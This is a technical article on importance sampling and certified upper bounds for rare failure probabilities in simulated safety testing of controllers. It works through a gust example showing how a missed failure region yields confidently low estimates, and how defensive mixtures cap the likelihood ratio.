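# High-confidence upper bounds on rare failure probabilities from importance sampling

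## Failure estimates, importance sampling and what an upper bound claims

Importance sampling is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it computes an average by random simulation. People mostly use it when the average depends on rare events, such as the failure of an insurance company or an electrical blackout, two examples from Owen's (2018) lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*. In safety testing, the rare event is a failure of the system under test. The tester simulates the system under conditions that make failures common, then multiplies each failure by a correction factor so that the average is right for the conditions the system will ordinarily meet. This can save an enormous amount of simulation, but if it is done badly, it returns a probability that is far too low, with a small error bar. Anyone who has to approve a system may therefore also want an upper bound, a number that lies above the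 true failure probability with, say, 95% confidence.

The system is often a controller, a program that reads the sensors of a car or an aircraft and selects its next action. Each simulated run has an input x, which consists of the initial condition and all disturbances during the run, such as gusts, sensor noise and the moves of other drivers. The nominal distribution p describes how likely each x is in operation. A specification separates good runs from bad ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance, in which two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The failure set F contains every x whose run violates the specification, and the failure probability μ is the probability that an x drawn from p is in F.

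For a run of many steps, x is a sequence. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) defines the density of this sequence as the density of the starting state times the density of the disturbance at each step. The simulator adds no further randomness in this set-up, so x alone determines whether the run fails.

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a small neural network controller by analysing its weights. Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this, so the tester has to treat the system as a black box, running the simulation on an input x and observing whether the system fails. Searching a black box for a single failure, or for the most likely failure, is useful for debugging but does not give μ.

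### Counting failures

Crude Monte Carlo, the obvious way to estimate μ, draws n inputs independently from p, runs them all, and reports K/n, where K is the number of failures. K follows a binomial distribution, so the estimate has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/n. Its relative error, the standard error divided by μ, is roughly 1/√(nμ). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100/μ runs, so Owen calculates that a probability of 10⁻⁹ needs about 10¹¹ runs.

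An upper bound asks for less than an estimate does, because it only has to be right on one side. For a binomial count there is an exact one, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound. Auffray, Barbillon and Marin (2011) state it in *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments*, a paper about simulations too expensive to run very often. Having seen K failures in n runs, take b to be the solution of

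Σ (k = 0 to K) C(n, k) b^k (1 − b)^(n−k) = δ,

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient and δ is the allowed probability of being wrong. (If every run failed, b is 1.) In words, b is the failure probability at which a count as low as K would turn up only with probability δ. The bound works because a higher failure probability makes low counts less likely. If the true μ is above b, then the tester has seen a count from the low end of the distribution, an end whose total probability under μ is less than δ. So b falls below μ in at most a fraction δ of experiments.

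With no failures at all the sum has one term, and the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ. Solving it gives

b = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

The approximation is slightly too high, which is the safe direction for an upper bound. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, which gives the "rule of three" that the bound after n clean runs is 3/n. Ten thousand clean runs therefore give a bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. One failure in ten thousand runs raises it to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, and two raise it to 6.3 × 10⁻⁴.

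When no failures occur in n runs, the upper bound shrinks only as 1/n. Auffray and colleagues point out that bounding μ by 10⁻⁵ at 90% confidence takes more than 230,000 runs without a failure. Their toy problem has a true failure probability of 4.72 × 10⁻⁴ and a limit of 100 runs. If none of those runs failed, the 95% upper bound would be about 3%, some sixty times the true probability. Civil aviation has set a level of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation for catastrophic failure conditions. Bounding a probability by 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence would take three billion runs without a failure.

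Choosing the wrong formula can also loosen the bound. For the zero-failure case, Corso and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded variables. With 10,000 runs and no failures, it gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻², 45 times looser than the exact one, because it doesn't account for the very small variance of a count near zero.

An upper bound can be loose and still be correct. In Owen's scheduling example, a software project has ten tasks of random length, and the aim is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. Two of 10,000 crude runs overran, which gives an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and an exact 95% upper bound of 6.3 × 10⁻⁴. His later importance-sampling run, with 200,000 draws, put the probability at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. By that estimate, the crude estimate was about six times too high because of an unlucky sample, and the upper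 bound was correct but about twenty times the probability.

### Sampling from somewhere else

Importance sampling replaces p with a proposal distribution q that produces failures more often. Each draw then carries a weight, or likelihood ratio, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimator is the average of the weights of the failing runs, with every safe run counting as zero:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) 1{xᵢ ∈ F}, with the xᵢ drawn independently from q.

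The symbol 1{xᵢ ∈ F} equals 1 when the run fails and 0 when it does not. If q produces some kind of failure a thousand times as often as p does, then each such failure counts for a thousandth. The proof that this is right on average takes two lines:

E_q[w(X) 1{X ∈ F}] = ∫_F (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx

= ∫_F p(x) dx = μ.

The cancellation works only if q is positive at every failing input that p can produce. If q is zero on part of F, the integral omits that part, and the estimator's expected value is μ minus the probability of that part under p.

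The variance is

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) [ ∫_F p(x)²/q(x) dx − μ² ].

Since p²/q = wp, Owen reads the integral as μ times the average weight of failures drawn from p. In crude Monte Carlo every weight is 1, and the formula reduces to μ(1 − μ)/n. A good proposal makes the weights on F much smaller than 1. A bad one draws some failures less often than p does, so they get huge weights when they appear, and the variance can be infinite even when crude Monte Carlo has finite variance on the same problem.

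The estimate has zero variance if the proposal is q(x) = p(x)/μ inside F and zero outside. Every draw is then a failure with weight exactly μ, so a single run gives the answer. This proposal can't be used in practice because it requires knowing μ, which the tester is trying to estimate, and F, which is unknown for a black box. It is still a useful target, and most practical methods look for failures first and then fit a proposal that resembles it.

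The gain can be very large even with a fairly naive choice of q. The textbook chapter *Importance sampling* estimates the probability that a random walk leaves the interval from −5 to 10 at the top. The walk starts at 0 and takes normally distributed steps with mean −1 and variance 1. A million crude runs produced no such exit, and the chapter rightly calls the resulting estimate of 0 useless, although the runs do give a 95% upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. The proposal removes the downward drift by changing the mean step to 0, and the weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step. A million runs from this proposal gave 6.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a margin of 0.33 × 10⁻¹⁰, and ten million gave 6.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a margin of about 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The upper bound from the crude runs was therefore correct but more than four thousand times too high.

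### A small example with a known answer

The methods are easier to compare on a problem where μ is known. Suppose the only disturbance is a single number X, such as the strength of a gust in standardized units, with nominal distribution N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller fails when X ≥ 4. Tables of the normal distribution give μ = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

Crude Monte Carlo with 10,000 runs would see 0.3 failures on average. Take instead the proposal N(4,1), the same bell curve moved so that its centre sits on the edge of the failure set. Half of its draws fail. The weight is the ratio of the two normal densities,

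w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

At x = 4 the weight is e⁻⁸, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, and at x = 5 it is 6 × 10⁻⁶. Ten thousand runs produce around 5,000 failures, each with a tiny weight, and the average over all runs is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

For this example, the integral in the variance formula has a closed form, e¹⁶ · P(Z ≥ 8) with Z standard normal, which equals 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. Subtracting μ² leaves a variance per run of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. With n = 10,000, the standard error of the estimate is 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about 2% of μ. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 70 million runs to reach the same standard error.

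Papers define "relative error" in different ways. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the variance of a single run divided by μ². This gives 4.5 for the proposal N(4,1) and about 31,600 for crude sampling. Dividing the 4.5 by n and taking the square root turns it back into 2%.

### Estimated and certified

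A report on this example might describe its result as unbiased, give a 95% confidence interval, or state an upper bound with 95% confidence. These are different claims, but people mix them up. For example, *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) invokes the central limit theorem for the unbiasedness of the estimator, although the two-line proof above needs no limit theorem and holds even for n = 1.

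An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, but it can still be badly wrong nearly every time. In the gust example, the true failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Crude Monte Carlo with 10,000 runs is unbiased, yet it returns 0 in about 73% of experiments and at least 1 × 10⁻⁴ in the rest, so no experiment gives an estimate close to the true value.

An asymptotic confidence interval adds a margin to the estimate, usually 1.96 standard errors on either side. The central limit theorem justifies this margin because the distribution of the estimate approaches a normal curve as n grows. The n required depends on the problem, and the tester has to compute the standard error from the same sample as the estimate. In the 73% of crude experiments that produce no failures, the sample variance is zero, so the interval shrinks to the point 0 and misses μ. A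 nominal 95% interval therefore contains μ in about 27% of crude experiments.

With the proposal N(4,1), the same recipe gives roughly 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ ± 0.13 × 10⁻⁵, and here it is fine. Arief and colleagues give a stronger guarantee that doesn't rely on large n. An unbiased average is within a fraction ε of μ with probability 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least (variance per run/μ²)/(δε²). Here the variance per run divided by μ² is about 4.5, so 10% accuracy with δ = 0.05 requires about 9,000 runs, and 10,000 are enough. But calculating the 4.5 required knowing exactly where the controller fails. A tester with a black box has only the sample variance, which would very probably show no sign of another failure region that N(4,1) almost never reaches. Arief and colleagues warn that standard diagnostic checks can miss the dangerous underestimate that would result.

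A certified upper bound is a number U, computed from the data, that is at least μ with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee must hold at the sample size actually used and for every failure set that the stated assumptions allow. The Clopper–Pearson bound qualifies, and it requires only independent draws from p and a number of runs fixed in advance. It would no longer qualify if the tester repaired the controller after a failure and restarted the count without reporting it. In the gust example, 10,000 runs will most often produce no failures, which gives a bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. That is about nine times the true probability, while the interval from N(4,1) ends only about 4% above it. But the Clopper–Pearson bound requires no assumption about where failures lie.

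The probability 1 − δ describes the procedure that produces the upper bound U. The failure probability μ is fixed, while U varies from one experiment to the next. With δ = 0.05, U falls below μ in at most 5% of experiments in the long run. Saying that μ itself has a 95% chance of lying below some value requires a prior distribution for μ. This is the Bayesian approach, which Corso and colleagues also describe. The two bounds mean different things, though they are nearly equal when the sample contains no failures and the prior is flat.

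The exact binomial bound does not apply directly to importance sampling, because failures have different weights and their weighted sum is not a binomial count. Replacements for the exact bound, such as concentration inequalities, require some information about how large the weights can get.

All of these statements concern the simulator and p. They apply to a real car or aircraft only if the simulator reproduces what the machine would do and p matches the conditions it will meet, and no number of simulated runs can establish either. The choice of p comes from expert judgement or recorded data, and the probability of a rare failure is very sensitive to the tails of p. If the real gusts in the example have a standard deviation of 1.1 rather than the assumed 1, the failure probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times the 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ estimated from simulation with a relative error of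 2%.

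## How a missed failure region produces a confident underestimate

Suppose the controller in the gust example still fails when X ≥ 4, but also fails in strong gusts from the opposite side, when X ≤ −3.5. Under the normal distribution, this new region has probability 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, so the true failure probability rises from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to μ = 2.64 × 10⁻⁴. The new region accounts for about 88% of failures.

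A tester who has found only the failures at X ≥ 4 will still use the proposal N(4,1). A draw lands at −3.5 or below, at least 7.5 standard deviations below the proposal's mean, with probability 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The chance of at least one such draw in 10,000 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The tester therefore gets a similar sample to before, with the same estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and relative error of 2%. But the estimate is now too low by a factor of eight, and the true probability μ lies about 350 standard errors above it.

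Crude Monte Carlo would do better here with the same 10,000 runs. It would produce 2.6 failures on average, and at least one in 93% of experiments. An experiment with no failures would still give a 95% upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is above μ.

### Unbiased and almost always wrong

The density of N(4,1) is positive everywhere, so the estimator is still unbiased, but its average is correct only because of extremely rare draws from the left region. The weight w(x) = exp(8 − 4x) equals e²², or 3.6 × 10⁹, at x = −3.5 and grows further to the left. Draws in the left region have an average weight of 7.3 × 10⁹, so after division by 10,000 runs, one such draw adds about 730,000 to the estimated probability. An experiment has a 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of containing such a draw, and multiplying this chance by 730,000 gives 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, the missing probability of the left region. About one experiment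 in three billion therefore returns an estimate near 730,000, and all the others leave the left region out.

The tester's variance estimate also misses the left region. In the formula for Var(μ̂), the right region contributes 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ to the integral and the left region contributes e¹⁶ · P(Z ≤ 0.5), or 6.1 × 10⁶. The true standard error with 10,000 runs is therefore about 25, which is 94,000 times μ, but the tester calculates 6.7 × 10⁻⁷.

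No sample could give the true relative error of 9.4 million percent. The terms of the estimator are never negative, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum, and the standard error computed from a sample therefore cannot exceed the estimate itself. Even if a draw landed on the left, the tester would see a relative error of only about 100%.

### The theorem of Arief and colleagues

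Arief and colleagues proved that this happens for a family of problems, in a theorem they call "Perils of under-estimation". In each problem, the input X has distribution N(0,1), the system fails when X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, and the proposal is N(γ,1). Here γ controls how rare failures are, and k lies between 0 and 3. The gust example has γ = 4 and k = 0.875.

The theorem concerns the ratio of a single run's second moment to its squared mean, μ². This ratio is one more than the run's variance divided by μ². Its true value grows exponentially in γ because the left region contributes e^(γ²) · P(Z ≤ (1 − k)γ) to the second moment. When k is below 1, this contribution is roughly e^(γ²), while μ² shrinks like e^(−k²γ²). When k is above 1, the ratio grows like e^(cγ²) with c = 2 − (k − 1)²/2, which is positive until k reaches 3. Beyond that point, failures on the left are so improbable under p that even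 their huge weights no longer make the ratio grow exponentially.

The estimate and its apparent error behave quite differently. Write Φ̄(γ) for P(X ≥ γ), the probability of the right region alone. If the number of runs n grows only polynomially in γ, then for any ε > 0

P( |μ̂ − Φ̄(γ)| > ε Φ̄(γ) ) = O( γ/(nε²) ).

So the estimate settles on Φ̄(γ), which is too small. The ratio computed from the sample settles too. For ε below 1, it exceeds

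(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)² · e^(γ²) Φ̄(2γ)/Φ̄(γ)²

only with probability O(γ/(nε²)), and apart from the factor in ε this limit grows merely in proportion to γ. In the gust example the ratio in the sample is about 5.5 and the true one is 8.8 × 10¹³.

Nearly every draw lands near γ, so the sample looks as if it came from a problem with only the right region. N(γ,1) is a good proposal for that smaller problem, so the estimate settles near the right region's probability, at a rate given by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average strays from its mean. The chance of a draw on the left shrinks exponentially in γ, too fast for a number of runs that grows polynomially in γ to make up for it. Adding runs makes the wrong estimate look more certain. In the gust example, a million runs would reduce the reported relative error to 0.2% around the same wrong value. An even chance of reaching the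 left region would take about 2 × 10¹³ runs.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, a 2021 conference paper by Arief, Huang and colleagues, gives an earlier version of the theorem with a weaker limit on the apparent error, of order n², which holds with probability above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Only the later version is informative, because the algebra above already shows that the ratio is below n whenever the sample contains a failure.

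### Underestimates in experiments

Testers of black-box systems rarely choose a proposal by hand. The cross-entropy method, a common way to automate the choice, starts with an easier event than failure, such as coming within some distance of a collision. It fits a distribution from a chosen family to the samples that reach this event, draws new samples from the fitted distribution, and repeats with harder events until the event is failure itself. Adaptive multilevel splitting also uses increasingly hard events, but it writes μ as a product of conditional probabilities and estimates each one by moving a population of points at random. Splitting doesn't use likelihood ratios, but it too can underestimate μ if the population never reaches some of the failures.

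Arief and colleagues compared both methods on a two-dimensional problem with a normal nominal distribution. Its failure set has two dominating points, each the most likely failure in its own part of the set. The failure probabilities are extremely small, such as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ at one setting. The reference values came from 50,000 draws from a mixture built with full knowledge of the failure set, while the two methods were limited to 30,000 samples.

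Cross-entropy with a single Gaussian found only one of the two points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet its reported relative error was below 5% at all but the rarest setting. That figure is presumably the standard error of the final estimate, since the variance ratio of a single run would be much larger. Splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. Cross-entropy performed well when the single Gaussian was replaced by a mixture of two, with nothing else changed, but a tester has to choose the number of Gaussians without knowing how many failure regions there are.

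A larger mixture does not always solve the problem. In another experiment, the input had five independent coordinates with variance 0.5, and failure meant lying at least 4.75 from the origin. The points at exactly that distance are all equally likely failures, so there are infinitely many dominating points. Cross-entropy with 25, 50 and 75 Gaussians underestimated the probability each time, although more Gaussians narrowed the gap. The reported relative errors were nonetheless small beyond 20,000 samples. Arief and colleagues give the target as about 1.18 × 10⁻⁸, but the exact chi-square calculation for the distribution they state gives 1.37 × 10⁻⁸, so their reference value also seems to be about 14% too low.

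Arief and colleagues also simulated a car that follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The lead driver's throttle changes at random every four seconds, which gives a 15-dimensional input, and a crash occurs when the gap between the cars becomes negative. With 10,000 samples, single-Gaussian cross-entropy and splitting both gave stable estimates. Cross-entropy with 64 Gaussians and a variant of the team's own method gave higher estimates, and the team concludes that the stable ones were too low. This evidence is weaker than in the other two problems because crude Monte Carlo produced no crashes and nobody knows the true probability. In response to these failures, the team developed a method that aims for an upper bound by assuming the failure set has a particular shape.

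### What the usual diagnostics measure

A careful tester would check the weights before trusting an estimate. Besides the relative error, there are three common checks:

- The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative as the weighted ones.
- The share of the largest weight in the total shows whether a single draw dominates.
- The Pareto tail fit fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights and estimates its shape parameter. A shape above 0.5 implies an infinite variance, and a common rule distrusts estimates with a shape above about 0.7.

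The tester can apply these checks to all draws or just to the failing ones, which are the only draws that contribute to the estimate. The table gives typical results for 10,000 draws from N(4,1) in the two-region example.

| Check | Failing draws only | All draws |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | about 1,800 | about 10 |
| Share of the largest weight | 0.1% | about a quarter |
| Pareto shape | close to −1 | above 1 |

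Every check passes easily on the failing draws. The weights in the right region can't exceed e⁻⁸, and many draws come close to that limit, so the fitted Pareto shape is negative, the most reassuring result possible. The weights of at least e²² don't affect any of these checks because no draw has one. A tail fit can extrapolate somewhat beyond the largest sampled weight, but only if the unseen weights follow the same pattern as the sampled ones. Here the unseen weights belong to a separate region and are 13 orders of magnitude larger.

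Every check fails when computed on all draws, but every check also fails in the original problem, where X ≥ 4 is the only failure region and N(4,1) gives an excellent estimate. The weights don't depend on which inputs fail, so the right-hand column is the same in both problems. A tester who rejected N(4,1) because of these failed checks would also reject good proposals.

### The average of all weights

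There is one more check, which is more informative because the correct answer is known in advance. For any proposal that is positive wherever p is,

E_q[w(X)] = ∫ (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx = ∫ p(x) dx = 1.

The average weight over all draws, failing or not, should be close to 1. With N(4,1) and 10,000 draws, it is typically near 0.5. In about 73% of experiments no draw falls below 0, so the half of the nominal distribution that lies there adds nothing to the average. The shortfall roughly measures the uncovered mass, which is the probability under p of inputs that the proposal reaches too rarely for the sample to provide information about them. The missing failures must lie in this uncovered half.

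The average-weight check doesn't show whether the uncovered half contains any failures. The average is also about 0.5 in the one-region problem, where nothing is missing from the estimate. The zero-variance proposal from the previous section does worst on this check, because each of its weights equals μ, so their average is μ instead of 1. Good importance sampling deliberately leaves out most safe inputs, which also lowers the average weight.

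The average weight can also come out at about 1 while a failure region is missing. Suppose the tester responds to the average of 0.5 by drawing half the samples from N(4,1) and half from p, but the simulator's gust model cuts off both distributions at −3.5. All weights are now below 2. The expected average is 1 − 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.99977. With 10,000 draws, its standard error is about 0.01, some forty times the shortfall, so the check passes even though the estimate is still 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

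Detecting such a gap from the average weight would take a great many runs. If the missed region has probability m under p and the weights have a variance near 1, the standard error of the average falls to m only after about 1/m² runs, or 18 million for m = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. Crude Monte Carlo would hit the region about once in every 4,300 runs. The average weight is therefore good at exposing large gaps in coverage, but a rare-failure region has low probability by definition. Looking for it by drawing part of the sample from the complete p, as a defensive mixture does, takes far fewer runs.

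### When a missed region does not matter

A missed region may contain so few failures that leaving it out is harmless. Bai, Huang and two colleagues (2021), who all also worked on the perils theorem, argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that the standard theory is too strict about such cases. The theory advises including every dominating point in the proposal, since leaving one out can make the variance explode. They argue that the explosion comes from draws that an experiment of reasonable size will almost never contain.

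In the gust example, variance can make a harmless omission look worse than a serious one. If the left region begins at −5.5 instead of −3.5, its probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.06% of μ, so missing it hardly matters. Yet the variance of a run divided by μ² is 5.9 × 10¹⁴, compared with 8.8 × 10¹³ when the region begins at −3.5 and missing it is a serious error.

Their alternative criterion, probabilistic efficiency, asks directly whether the estimate is close to μ with high probability when n is moderate. To see what it requires, split the failure set into a part F₁ that the proposal covers well and a remainder F₂, with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂ under p. Let q(F₂) be the chance that one draw from the proposal lands in F₂. Bai and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the relative error of the estimate is at most

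√( Var(Z₁) / (n μ₁² (ε − n q(F₂))) ) + μ₂/μ,

where Z₁ is the contribution of a single run from F₁, and n q(F₂) is below ε. The square root is ordinary sampling error. To it the formula adds μ₂/μ, the missed share of the failure probability. In the gust example with ε = 0.05, the square root is about 0.09 and the missed share is 0.88. The formula therefore allows a relative error of 97%. If the left region begins at −5.5, the missed share is 0.0006 and the limit is about 10%.

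The tester sees the same data in both versions, so they can't tell from the sample which limit applies. To use the result, they have to know that μ₂/μ is small, which is information about failures the proposal did not reach. For families of problems in which failures become ever rarer, Bai and colleagues show that a proposal centred on the most likely failure point is enough when there is only one such point. In the gust example that point is −3.5, not 4, so the tester who used N(4,1) centred the proposal on the wrong point. A proposal centred on −3.5 would still have given an estimate 12% too low, which is not an upper bound.

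Their experiments show that the approach can work well in practice. In one, they estimate the probability that a ten-step random walk crosses a level. At the rarest setting they compared, a proposal with one of the ten dominating points gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 0.52 × 10⁻⁸, and a proposal with all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 1.12 × 10⁻⁸. In another, they add random noise to all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and estimate how often a small neural network misreads it. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and there may be many more. Proposals with 1, 20 and 40 of them gave nearly identical estimates, which agreed with crude Monte Carlo wherever it could produce a result.

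The omitted points in these two problems were less isolated than the left region of the gust example. At most about 1% of the 10,000 draws landed in failures outside the half-space of the chosen point (the region for which that point is the most likely failure), but that was still dozens of draws. Those failures made up roughly 15–26% of the probability, and the estimates included them because the proposal reached them. To explain the good results, Bai and colleagues had to divide the failure set differently, so that the part the samples would miss was negligible. To measure that part, they needed additional simulations aimed at dominating points they had already found.

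When the same random walk can fail by crossing the level in either direction, it has two equally likely failure points, far apart. At the least rare setting, a proposal covering only one of them gave an estimate of 3.18 × 10⁻⁴ with a margin of 0.18 × 10⁻⁴, while a proposal covering both gave 6.15 × 10⁻⁴. The chance that even one of the 10,000 draws from the one-sided proposal reached the missed failures was below 1%. Bai and colleagues call this proposal "weakly" efficient because it gets the order of magnitude right. That may be good enough for a rough risk estimate, but a tester who needs an upper bound can't accept about half the true value. Bai and colleagues offer weak efficiency as a complement to variance-based criteria, which they consider safer when one can find all the dominating points.

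### Searching for several regions

A natural response to a missed failure region is to search more thoroughly. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) explains that an earlier adaptive method settles on one region because it moves a single proposal at each step to the sample with the highest target density. It therefore follows whichever kind of failure looks most promising early on. Helal and Elvira's method adapts a set of proposals, using a performance score that is positive for safe runs and negative for failures. Each round lowers a threshold on this score and uses the samples that score below it to set the next threshold and move the proposals. It also shuffles these samples to keep them diverse and estimates the proposals' covariance with a shrinkage estimator meant to stay robust in high dimensions.

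The weighting also helps. Each draw gets the weight p(x)/ψ(x), where ψ is the average density of all the proposals, rather than the density of the one that produced the draw. A draw that is unlikely under its own proposal therefore keeps a moderate weight if another proposal covers that region well. Helal and Elvira report accurate estimates with fewer samples than competing methods on benchmark problems with several failure modes.

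This kind of search depends on a score that changes before the system fails. If the gust controller's performance worsens gradually on both sides of zero, the early rounds will include poor runs on both sides, and the proposals can shift toward both. But if the controller performs perfectly down to −3.5 and then fails suddenly, nothing in the score will direct the search to the left. A search that finds five failure regions may still have missed a sixth.

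The same difficulty arises with language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model's output has some rare property, given a fixed prompt. The nominal distribution is the model's own distribution over outputs, and the proposal is a copy of the model with parameters altered to make the property more common. The paper uses the term under-coverage for a proposal that gives too little probability to some outputs that matter under the original model.

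Under-coverage arises easily here because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so modest differences at each step can multiply into an enormous weight. The number of possible outputs is also vast. Even GPT-2 Small, an early and small language model, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences. Training that makes the property more common can also concentrate the proposal on a few outputs that are easy to find. To counter this, Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust how far the copy may depart from the original. They describe the effective sample size as a diagnostic of the weights' observed stability, so it has the blind spot described above.

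They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, and obtained a reference probability for each event independently. They avoided scoring the method by its mean squared relative error because repeated runs can greatly underestimate that error. In the gust example, a thousand repetitions of the two-region experiment would put it at about 0.77, because every estimate is 88% too low, but its true value is about 9 × 10⁹. They measured the number of orders of magnitude within which 95% of repeated estimates fall of the reference probability. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, this averaged 1.2, a factor of about 16, with 128 draws per estimate after training. On the same measure, the two-region gust estimate would be 0.92 orders of magnitude off, and the error would be visible because μ is known.

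## Bounding the likelihood ratio before running simulations

Because the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) doesn't involve the controller, a tester can study it before running any simulations. This is the first step towards a certified upper bound, because the largest possible weight limits how much failure probability a sample can miss undetected. In the gust example, the weight exp(8 − 4x) grows without limit as x falls, so the tester can already tell that sampling from N(4,1) might miss failures on the left.

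### Why an upper bound needs a ceiling

Each run contributes Z = w(X) 1{X ∈ F} to the estimate. Z is never negative and has mean μ, which is already enough for a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, an average of non-negative variables reaches 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Therefore

P(μ̂ ≥ μ/δ) ≤ δ,

and δμ̂ lies below μ with probability at least 1 − δ, at any sample size and for any weights. In the two-region gust example, the estimate of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ gives a 95% lower bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The bound is weak but correct, since the true μ is 2.64 × 10⁻⁴.

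No similar method gives a useful upper bound. If Z equals 10⁶ with probability 10⁻⁹ and is otherwise 0, its mean is 0.001, but about 99,999 of every 100,000 experiments with 10,000 runs produce only zeros. A valid 95% upper bound must therefore be at least 0.001 whenever the sample is all zeros, even though a system that never fails would produce the same sample. Otherwise, the bound would be wrong in nearly every experiment on the first system. If Z instead equals 10⁹ with the same probability, its mean is 1, and all-zero samples are just as likely. The upper bound for such a sample must then be 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

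A ceiling on Z removes this problem. If Z can't exceed W, then a mean of μ requires Z to be positive with probability at least μ/W. A sample of n zeros then has probability at most (1 − μ/W)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for μ gives the upper bound

W(1 − δ^(1/n)) ≈ W ln(1/δ)/n,

or about 3W/n at 95% confidence. With W = 1 this is the rule of three from crude Monte Carlo. A ceiling of 10 makes the bound ten times larger, and a ceiling of 0.001 makes it a thousand times smaller. Samples that contain failures need more elaborate inequalities, but those depend on a ceiling too.

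### The ceiling over all inputs and the ceiling over failures

The weight ceiling W_max is the upper limit of w(x) over all inputs x. The failure-set weight ceiling b is the upper limit over inputs in F. Z is zero for safe runs, so it never exceeds b, which may be far smaller than W_max.

In the one-region gust example, the proposal is N(4,1) and the largest weight on X ≥ 4 is at x = 4, so b = e⁻⁸, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, while W_max is infinite. For a proposal N(θ,1), b = exp(θ²/2 − 4θ), which is smallest at θ = 4. Moving the centre to 3 or 5 raises b by 65%. More generally, Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends placing the mean of the proposal on the boundary of the failure region. This minimizes the largest weight over that region when the inputs are normal.

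The value b = e⁻⁸ holds only if the controller never fails at X < 4. If it also fails at X ≤ −3.5, b is infinite. A tester can calculate W_max from p and q alone, but calculating b also requires knowing where the controller can fail, so showing that b is small requires a proof about the controller.

The largest weight in the sample is not a substitute for either ceiling. Among 10,000 draws from N(4,1), it is typically around a thousand, although the true W_max is infinite. The failing draws don't reveal the left region, just as the diagnostics in the previous section didn't. Hesterberg also warns that observed weights may never reveal that the weight function is unbounded.

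Comparing the tails of p and q shows whether W_max is finite. Owen notes that a Student t proposal is safe for a normal p because its tails are heavier, and that swapping the two distributions causes trouble. Hard physical limits on the inputs often make W_max finite, but it may be too large to help. If gusts in the example are limited to ±6, the weight under N(4,1) still reaches about e³², or 8 × 10¹³.

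### Mixing the nominal distribution back in

A simple way to obtain a useful W_max is to draw some of the inputs from p itself. Let s be a failure-seeking distribution, such as N(4,1), and let α be a number between 0 and 1. The defensive mixture draws from s with probability α and from p with probability 1 − α, so its density is

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x).

The weight is then

w(x) = p(x) / [α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)]

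≤ p(x) / [(1 − α) p(x)] = 1/(1 − α).

The inequality holds because dropping the non-negative term α s(x) cannot increase the denominator. The weight therefore never exceeds W_max = 1/(1 − α), however badly the tester chose s. It reaches or comes close to this limit wherever s is zero or negligible compared with p.

Hesterberg proposed this method in 1987. His 1995 paper presents it as an answer to a textbook's warning that importance sampling is risky in many dimensions because users have no practical protection against a badly chosen proposal. He writes λ for the share of samples drawn from p, so his ceiling on the likelihood ratio is 1/λ. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives the ceiling in the form used here as a step towards a certified upper bound on the failure probability.

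The ceiling also limits the variance. The integral of p²/q over F is at most W_max times μ, so

Var(μ̂) ≤ (1/n) [ μ/(1 − α) − μ² ].

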